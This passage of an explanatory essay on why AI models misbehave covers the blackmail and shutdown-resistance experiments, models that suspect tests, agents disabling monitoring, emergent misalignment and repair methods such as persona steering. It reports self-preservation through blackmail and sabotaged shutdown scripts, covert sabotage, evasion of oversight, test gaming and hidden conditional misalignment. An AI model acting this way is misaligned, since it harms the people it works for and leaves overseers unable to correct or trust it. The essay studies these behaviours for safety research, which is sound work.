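Researchers can test whether a fact in the scenario matters by changing it and running the model again. Anthropic suspected that models blackmailed Kyle because the company's plans conflicted with a goal in their instructions, so it removed the goal and added an email saying that the replacement system had the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, so a conflict over goals was not necessary. This result comes from a passage of the study that a reader quotes in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

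In some of these runs, the models wrote that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. In others, they wrote that the new system might not really have the same priorities, or gave Kyle's affair as a reason to distrust him. Some made up a rule that permitted self-preservation. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but could not say how much each contributed.

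Another variation added instructions, including "Do not spread non-business personal affairs or use them as leverage." Live Science reports that such written instructions made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. The absence of a clear prohibition was thus a cause of some of the blackmail, in the same sense that the unlocked drawer was a cause of Ruth's theft, though it was presumably not anyone's reason for the blackmail.

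### A survival drive or an unclear instruction?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used rewording in a different scenario to test self-preservation more directly. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. In the DeepMind version, a model works through maths problems by repeatedly requesting the next one. On its third request, it also receives a warning that the next request will shut it down. If it makes that request, it cannot submit its answers.

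Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran each version of the scenario 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| The shutdown warning comes as a surprise | 7% |
| The instructions mention a possible shutdown and say to allow it | 84% |
| The instructions also say that allowing shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| As above, but someone will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
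| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates the model's misbehaviour, because the researchers counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. That included trying to submit answers early or looking at a file. But in some runs the model did try to disable or rename the shutdown script, even though it had been instructed to allow a shutdown.

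If the model had been trying to survive, the prospect of being wiped should have made it less cooperative, but it complied in all 1,000 runs. Rare failures are still possible, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance (0.997<sup>1000</sup>) of showing none. But a survival drive that affected fewer than 0.3% of runs cannot explain why a model failed to comply in 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

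Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was trying to finish its maths problems and did not know which instruction took priority. When it failed to comply despite the advance notice, its reasoning always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. One reader objected that this does not remove the worry, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody shuts you down. A model may therefore resist shutdown for the sake of its task, the reader argued, and a clear instruction may just outweigh that consideration. Nanda replied that a goal supplied by a user differs importantly from one that a model carries between situations, because users can limit the goals they supply.

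Both can accept the results in the table. They disagree about how dangerous a model would be if it resisted shutdown only to finish its work, and about whether clear instructions would still restrain more capable models. The unfinished task fits the evidence on Gemini's behaviour in these runs better than a wish to survive does, but it may not be the whole explanation for every model. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, also found that some models sometimes subverted the shutdown. The models' behaviour depended on the wording, and they were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

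The same explanation does not transfer easily to the blackmail, because most models blackmailed Kyle even when they had no explicit goal to finish.

### Steering "desperation"

In their 2026 paper *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on those stories to find a feature for each emotion. They then steered the model towards or away from an emotion while it dealt with the emails.

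The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the rate without steering. *Registering a prediction based on Anthropic's emotions paper* quotes the other rates, all at the same steering strength.

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards desperation multiplied the blackmail rate by R = 72/22, or about 3.3. By the formula (R − 1)/R, at least 69% of the steered runs that ended in blackmail would not have done so without the steering. The researchers controlled the steering and measured both rates on the same model with the same emails, whereas the rates for CTE were invented.

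The 72% rate shows that extra desperation can produce blackmail. The 0% rate when desperation was reduced is more relevant to the original behaviour, because it suggests that the model needed some of its normal "desperate" activity to blackmail anyone. With added desperation, the model also reasoned differently, writing that it was "about to be permanently destroyed in minutes".

The experiment used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that a feature may have picked up incidental details of the stories along with the emotion. For example, if most of the desperate characters were running out of time, the feature might partly represent deadlines. The feature also follows whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the model, the user or a fictional character, rather than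 a lasting mood.

Steering can also lower a blackmail rate by damaging the model. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports an independent check for this in Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model. Without steering, Gemma blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs. Mild steering towards "calm" reduced this to 13%, and every reply still made sense. Steering towards "desperate" raised it to 80%, though a fifth of the replies became incoherent. At twice the strength, steering towards "calm" ended the blackmail and left 73% of replies coherent, while four random patterns of the same strength produced only nonsense.

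The calming effect is probably real, but the evidence for the opposite effect is weak. With 15 runs in each condition, the rise from 67% to 80% is only two more cases of blackmail.

In the Gemma test, another pattern also distinguished runs about to end in blackmail from the others, with an AUC of about 0.74. Adding or subtracting this pattern barely affected the outcome. Removing it from every layer brought blackmail down to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish. The pattern was about 75% aligned with the "desperate" one, and it is unclear why only the "desperate" one worked. The two may differ in content, or the experiment may have applied them in different layers and at different strengths.

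### Emotion or situation?

The Cambridge cosmologist Hiranya Peiris (2026) offers another reading of Anthropic's results in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. The model may represent its situation, such as having few options left or being observed, and the "desperate" feature may track this only because people describe such situations in emotional language. If so, the model would blackmail Kyle because stories about cornered characters tend to continue that way.

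Peiris draws on several findings by Anthropic. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more on programming tasks, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Steering it away from calm also made it cheat more, and it wrote agitated outbursts in capital letters. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, features for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and features for negative emotions made them less common. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that distress causes misconduct.

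Peiris also discusses a case in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" feature grew more active while the model was stuck and less active once it settled on a trick. Features for hope and satisfaction then became more active as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks this would be odd if the features represented emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are also pleased with wrong answers they believe are right, so this example does not strongly favour either reading.

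The earlier findings are harder to dismiss, though different emotions can lead people into different kinds of trouble too. Peiris objects that if any emotion can explain any misconduct, the emotional account becomes almost impossible to refute. She proposes that a better test would be to check whether emotion features were active in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had studied these episodes but had published only other kinds of features for them. If the emotion features were inactive while features for concealment were active, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

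This is Poldrack's problem of reverse inference, with a feature in place of a brain region. But steering the model by adding the "desperate" feature made blackmail more common, so the feature can be a cause even if its label is wrong.

Anthropic's explanation for the tendency fits both readings. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came largely from the model's initial training on huge amounts of text. It also thinks the later safety training, which used mostly ordinary chats, did too little to discourage blackmail when the model acted on its own. According to Peiris, the emotion features also arose in the initial training.

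### Rerunning one decision

Gemma blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs. The scenario and the model's weights were identical every time, so neither can explain why only some runs ended in blackmail. The difference came from the random draws that select each token. A different draw slightly changes a sentence, and later sentences build on that change, so the runs become increasingly different.

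Researchers can locate where this happened. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the share of runs that end in blackmail when the model starts from the prompt alone, and let p<sub>i</sub> be the share when it continues from the end of its i-th sentence. The effect of that sentence is then

p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i−1</sub>

Macar and colleagues used this measure to study how a model screens job applicants. In a run that ended in blackmail, the last p is 1, so the effects of all the sentences add up to 1 − p<sub>0</sub>. The numbers below are invented.

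| The model has written | Reruns from here that end in blackmail | Effect of the latest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | |
| That Kyle will replace it today | 62% | +2 points |
| That Kyle is having an affair | 70% | +8 points |
| That it could email Kyle and mention the affair | 95% | +25 points |
| The threatening email | 100% | +5 points |

Someone asking why this run ended in blackmail could learn that the model was already more likely than not to choose blackmail, and that the idea of the email was the decisive step. Further reruns with altered emails would show which facts made blackmail 60% likely. The Gemma test suggests that a real decision can develop in a similar way. The model's activations revealed what it would do only near the end of its reasoning, not when it first noticed that it had leverage over the executive.

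An AI researcher can make a comparison group as large as she likes by rerunning the same model with the same emails. A detective cannot return Tamura to the lobby a hundred times, with and without CTE, or with a healthy brain but the belief that he had CTE, so an expert has to reason from other people who resemble him. The model also has no memory of earlier runs, whereas the volunteers who carried imaginary suitcases could learn from one trial to the next.

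These reruns partly explain a single act. They show which facts and sentences changed the odds of blackmail, but not how the network turned a threat and a secret into a plan. Sometimes the model wrote one sentence instead of another only because of a random draw. Few people would accept that as an explanation of a murder, but it may be the full explanation of that step.

### When a model suspects a test

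Rerunning the test repeats the same scenario, so the model may still behave differently elsewhere if it treated the danger in the test as possibly fake. In the first version of the shutdown experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the warning was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. This rose to 89% in the version that mentioned a possible shutdown in advance. Replying to a reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one of the researchers compares the model to someone in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game early. That person may well assume that getting round this rule is the real puzzle.

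In that case, suspicion may have caused some of the apparent misconduct. It could also hide misconduct, if a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. This affects how to interpret the perfect scores of recent Claude models. Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 4.5, the first of these models, in which the company declined to report full results for blackmail and two related scenarios. The model had often said that it suspected a test, and Anthropic thought it was probably aware of being tested even when it did not say so. The company wrote that it did "not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in similar real situations.

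A score of zero on the blackmail test can mean that the model would not blackmail anyone, that it recognised a famous test, or that it had learned the right answer from training on similar scenarios. Anthropic accepts that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

Comparing runs in which a model writes that it might be in a test with runs in which it doesn't gives only weak evidence about whether suspicion affects its behaviour. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. There are too few runs to show a difference, and the model may have suspected a test in some of those 8 runs without writing it down. A better comparison would change only the suspicion, as steering tries to do for desperation.

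Even a company with full access to its models may be unable to explain what they did in real work. In October 2026, OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for two incidents in which its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

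## A model that became broadly harmful after narrow training

A developer who cannot explain a fault may still be able to correct it. This is easiest to test on a fault that researchers caused, because they know when it began and can reproduce it. Jan Betley and colleagues described such a fault in early 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights.

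### Insecure code and harmful advice

The examples were 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. After training on them, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper. It also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

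On eight selected questions, such as how to make money quickly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it was only 6% on a wider set of 48.

Betley and colleagues tested whether the code itself was responsible by keeping the insecure answers but changing the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. A model fine-tuned on these examples gave almost no harmful answers to the same questions. Their explanation was that writing insecure code on request does not imply bad intentions, whereas secretly giving it to someone who wanted working code does. Similarly, if Ruth's manager had told her to take £300 out of the till, taking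 it would not show whether she was honest.

Nadaf describes a way this could make a model worse in general, which is that training treats the examples as evidence about what kind of author would write them. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture. If a malicious author is L times as likely as a helpful one to write each example, then after n independent examples

odds of a malicious author = starting odds × L<sup>n</sup>

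Suppose the starting odds that the author is malicious rather than helpful are 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious author writes flawed code without warning half the time, while a helpful author does so one time in fifty. Then L is 25, and three examples are enough to make a malicious author more likely than a helpful one. If the user asked for flawed code, both authors would supply it, so L is 1 and the odds never change. These numbers are invented, and training does not explicitly do this calculation. The rival explanation is that fine-tuning changes weights the model uses for many purposes, and the broad harm is a by-product.

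The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly learned the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. The teaching control does not always remove the effect, either. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, the versions trained on code for teaching gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code.

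### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who asked for ideas because they needed money quickly.

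They then trained a sparse autoencoder that described GPT-4o's activations with 2.1 million features, and ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. For each feature they calculated

Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

A large Δ shows only that a feature changed along with the behaviour. The researchers therefore took 1,000 of the features that had increased most and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent, then read the texts that most strongly activated each of the ten.

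The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by telling it to play a character without rules. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

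The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its initial training on text. Imitating a character who gives terrible advice makes the bad examples easier to predict, so fine-tuning strengthens that character. The character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model does too. Some fine-tuned models produced written reasoning about playing a "bad boy persona", which fits this explanation.

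Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They picked about 30 candidate features per model, and a fifth of these produced misalignment when added. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, while fine-tuning never raised it above 35%. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect.

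Subtracting features was less dependable. Subtracting one feature reduced misalignment in a misaligned model to about 1%, but in two of the four models, subtracting the features best at causing misalignment failed to repair it across different kinds of bad training. A feature can be enough to produce a behaviour without being what produced it in a particular model. Anyone explaining that model has to show that removing the feature also removes the behaviour.

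### Retraining without knowing the cause

Wang and colleagues also repaired the model without using the feature. They took the version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

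A developer could have done this without knowing anything about personas. But the main test did not detect that the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice mostly stopped the bad training from spreading to other subjects, without undoing it. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level even after 180 training steps.

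The data may also partly explain the speed of the repair. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the same almost immediate recovery at first, but reports that both the misalignment and the recovery were highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training examples.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment remains after retraining. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then behaved almost perfectly on the standard questions. But when the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembled the original programming tasks, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time.

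That is still a low rate, so retraining had removed most of the problem. Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid much more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the figure was 22.3% when the questions used the programming format.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. After training on data in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned if the person was bored on a fishing trip. Repeating the road trip question would not have revealed this, because it doesn't mention fishing.

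The same method cast doubt on the teaching control. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, passed the standard test after training on insecure code for teaching. But when the researchers presented the questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o's rate under the same conditions was 0.3%, so Betley's original finding about that model largely stands.

### Finding the cause in the training data

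A developer who knows which examples caused a fault can remove or replace them. Testing behaviour is a poor way to find those examples, because a model can learn from bad data before its answers change. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But the "toxic persona" feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the model still scored zero for misalignment, so the internal explanation served as an early warning of a problem with the data.

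Tracing a fault back to the original training text is harder. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The form of the examples or their machine-written style therefore matters as well as their subject, so subject alone is not enough to identify a text as a cause.

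Anthropic's work on blackmail is the most detailed example of a company using a suspected cause of misbehaviour to correct a released line of models. Anthropic blamed the blackmail mainly on gaps in its safety training, after considering whether that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or whether training for other skills had caused it as a side effect. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, possibly because safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude.

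The company tried several sets of extra training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misconduct across three tests, including the blackmail scenario.

| Extra training data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
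| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempt it to do had little effect. Most of the improvement came from adding the reasons. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set while using a small fraction of the data, even though in them the user faces the difficult choice and the AI only gives advice.

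That last result is better evidence of a real correction. A model trained on copies of a test may learn only to pass the test, but advice about someone else's dilemma looks very different from a scenario in which the model itself can send threatening emails. Anthropic found that training on test-like scenarios improved the test scores but not the results of wider audits, whereas the model trained on advice did better on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

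The models in these experiments finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so that training could not have included it. This removes one doubt about later models' perfect scores, but others remain because the tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct. The company also admits that it cannot fully explain the mechanism behind several of its results. It found a plausible cause in training without needing to trace how that cause led to a particular threat.

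Another method, inoculation prompting, keeps the training examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. This applies the idea behind the teaching control as a treatment, and it has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues used it on GPT-4.1 with data that otherwise led the model to say it was Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Most of the treated versions did so 1% of the time or less, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back. Some versions also did it when told never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording was similar to the inoculation instruction.

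### Changing a feature

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are patterns of activation for traits such as flattery or making things up. To find one, they instructed a model to show the trait while answering questions, then to avoid it, and subtracted one average activation from the other. Developers can subtract the vector while the finished model runs to suppress the trait. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which the researchers call preventative steering.

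It sounds odd to prevent a trait by adding it, but simple arithmetic explains the idea. Suppose the training examples call for a trait at strength t. The researchers supply an amount c through the vector, and the weights supply an amount w. Training pushes the total towards what the examples call for:

w + c = t, so w = t − c

When the researchers remove the vector, only t − c remains. Subtracting the vector during training has the opposite effect, because the weights must offset the subtraction and end at t + c. This fits a result that Nadaf reviews, in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why steering against a trait during training can strengthen it.

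Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else the method changes. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encouraged them to make things up, with and without preventative steering. Even at the highest steering strength, the models still made things up in at least 70% of cases. But steering had an unintended benefit in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of harmful requests it carried out in a standard safety test fell from 72% to 4%. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In a Llama model, it raised the success of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same test but improved the result on another safety test. The models' answers stayed coherent, so a check of their general quality would have missed these changes. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences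 may be noise.

Steering a model after training often corrects only part of its misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty reduced this to 21–24%, even though its score on an honesty test rose above the original model's.

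Blocking features during training has produced larger effects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 features that could both cause and repair misalignment in a small Llama model. They then added a penalty to the quantity that fine-tuning tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (growth of the harmful features)<sup>2</sup>

This description is simplified, since some of the features are protective and the penalty applies when those shrink. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers 40% of the time. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A more moderate penalty removed 93% of the misalignment, averaged over six kinds of bad training data, with little loss of quality.

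When the researchers trained the model on the same data for longer, the misalignment gradually came back. Restoring the original model's activations at the blocked layer eliminated it again, so the harmful signal was still present there, in features that the penalty did not cover. A new search found some of these features, and blocking them too kept misalignment lower. Training still rewarded bad financial advice, so it strengthened other features that could help produce that advice, much as Google's accidental penalty led to hacks that the model did not mention.

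Nadaf found a larger pattern, made up of several directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B, before the model had any bad training. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. But removing Nadaf's pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the examples. The method may therefore prevent a model from representing any bad character, which would be a drawback for a model that has to write fiction or recognise fraud. When the pattern was removed only after the model had become misaligned, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared.

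### Removed or only hidden?

Each of these corrections can make misconduct disappear from a test. They differ in what a good result rules out.

| Correction | What a good result shows | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on good examples | The model behaves well on the questions it was asked | Misconduct on prompts that resemble the bad examples |
| Changing the training data to address a suspected cause | Behaviour also improves in situations unlike the new data | Faults with other causes, or in situations nobody tested |
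| Changing a feature | The feature affects the behaviour, if changing a random one does not | Other features that can produce the same behaviour |

Access to a model's internals allows a more direct test. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to remove the harmful pattern, then added the pattern back to its activations in increasing amounts. If the edit had removed the model's tendency, bringing the misconduct back should have taken a larger amount than in the unedited model, but it took the same amount. When he searched the edited model for the pattern again, he found about 97% of it in the place he had tried to remove it from, so the edit had left the tendency intact even though it targeted a real cause.

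Relearning speed offers another test of whether a repair is complete. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that good training leaves a trace even after later training has undone its visible effects, so the model recovers its good behaviour faster the second time. Bad training could leave a similar trace. A developer could therefore train both a repaired model and one that was never misaligned on a few bad examples. If the repaired model becomes misaligned sooner, the repair was incomplete, even if the two models had identical scores beforehand.

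These tests need something specific to look for, such as a known pattern or a set of bad examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could produce it on demand and had the model from before it went wrong. The "toxic persona" feature was useful slightly beyond that case. It was more active than normal in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the main test for misalignment.

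### Treating offenders

Most treatment of offenders resembles retraining more than surgery. The Virginia teacher's doctors removed a tumour, but a prison psychologist usually has nothing like that to remove. In a cognitive behavioural programme, offenders learn to notice the thoughts that lead them into trouble, question them and practise other responses. The people running the programme don't need to know what happened in an offender's brain during the crime.

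*Effects of Cognitive-Behavioral Programs for Criminal Offenders* (Lipsey, Landenberger and Wilson, 2007) combined 58 studies of adults and juveniles. The odds of not reoffending in roughly the first year were 1.53 times as high for people who took part in a programme as for those who did not. In the average study, this meant 30% reoffended instead of 40%. Programmes worked better when staff delivered them well, when participants were at higher risk of reoffending, and when the content included anger control and solving problems with other people. The brand of programme made no difference. These comparisons can help someone design a programme, but they do not explain why any particular person stopped offending.

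Some of the 58 studies did not assign people to treatment at random, so the treated offenders may have been more motivated to begin with. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) included only randomised trials of treatment in prison. Across 29 trials with 9,443 participants, treatment multiplied the odds of reoffending by 0.72. Without the trials that had fewer than 50 people in the treatment group, the figure was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.11. That range includes 1, so the larger trials are compatible with no benefit.

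Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the table converts them into rates. If 40% would reoffend without treatment, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying these odds by the odds ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new rate.

| Evidence | Odds ratio for reoffending | Would reoffend with treatment, if 40% would without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsey and colleagues, 58 studies | 0.65 | 30% |
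| Beaudry and colleagues, all 29 trials | 0.72 | 32% |
| Beaudry and colleagues, without small trials | 0.87 | 37% (range 31% to 43%) |

Small trials often show larger effects because researchers are less likely to publish a small trial that showed no effect. Staff may also deliver a programme more carefully to a few dozen people than to hundreds. The last row is therefore probably the best guide to what a prison system could expect, and it suggests a modest benefit at best.

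This is a much weaker correction than GPT-4o's, which went from widespread harmful advice to almost none after about 120 examples. But GPT-4o's fault was new and came from a single set of training data, whereas decades of experiences may have contributed to an offender's crime. Researchers could also compare GPT-4o with the same model before its bad training. With offenders, they have to compare groups, and they can't tell who among those who stayed out of trouble would have done so anyway.

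The offender trials have one advantage over the standard questions for language models because they measure what people do after release, among the friends, money problems and opportunities that surrounded their earlier crimes. Someone who behaves well only in prison counts as a failure if the police catch him offending afterwards, but as a success if he reoffends without being caught.

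## What people conclude from human opacity

Most people who write about opacity agree that nobody can read a decision from another person's brain and that people often misdescribe their own reasons, but they draw different conclusions about AI. Some think AI systems cannot be explained in detail, and others think it would be unfair to demand a detailed explanation. Still others argue that explaining a decision does not require looking inside the brain or system that made it.

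### Is a detailed explanation out of reach?

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits.

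They also cite the field's record up to May 2025. Researchers use saliency maps to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, but in one test the maps barely changed when researchers filled layers of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to quite different ones. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but those parts performed worse when the team changed the task's format slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

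This record is a good reason to distrust any single label or circuit. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because each failure was specific to one method and other methods have done better. Circuit tracing predicted which wrong answer Haiku would give when researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, though the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of prompts.

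Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, but much of a model's complexity exists to handle them, and they are often the dangerous ones. For example, the model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes behaved well until someone mentioned a fishing trip, and a summary of its usual behaviour would have left that out.

None of this leads them to ignore what happens inside a model. The method they favour, representation engineering, works much like persona vectors.

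In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) reaches the stronger conclusion that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. Listing every fact and weight would just reproduce the network and teach the applicant nothing, while naming only the top two facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

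Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2<sup>N</sup> strings of N ones and zeros, but the number of shorter strings, including the empty one, is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>N−1</sup> = 2<sup>N</sup> − 1

No method can shorten every string without losing information. Most strings can hardly be shortened, since fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 digits or more. If explaining a decision means compressing the model and its input without loss, some decisions have no short explanation.

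The mathematics is correct, but explaining a decision doesn't have to mean that. The result covers all possible strings, most of which are random, whereas a trained network has learned regularities. More importantly, an explanation of one decision can leave out whatever made no difference to it. Suppose the network adds up a contribution from each fact and refuses the loan if the total is below zero. An explanation of a refusal can then leave out any fact that contributed nothing.

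| | Contributions | Total | Total after setting the largest contribution to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First applicant** | Missed payments −8, the other 99 facts +5 altogether | −3 | +5, so the network would approve the loan |
| **Second applicant** | −0.03 from each of the 100 facts | −3 | −2.97, so the network would still refuse |

The first applicant can learn that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed payments. This explanation is short, easy to understand and completely accurate, although it leaves out 99 of the facts. No single fact made the difference for the second applicant, so an accurate short explanation would be that many small things counted against him, which gives him little to act on. Yampolskiy may be right about decisions like the second one, and choosing a parking spot may be another such decision.

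He adds that people might not understand even an exact explanation. A chess computer can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other justifications could be too long or difficult for anyone to follow. This is a serious possibility for systems far more capable than people. He is less convincing when he cites split-brain experiments as evidence that people are black boxes too. The patient wrongly explained why he had chosen a shovel, but the experimenters had a short, accurate explanation.

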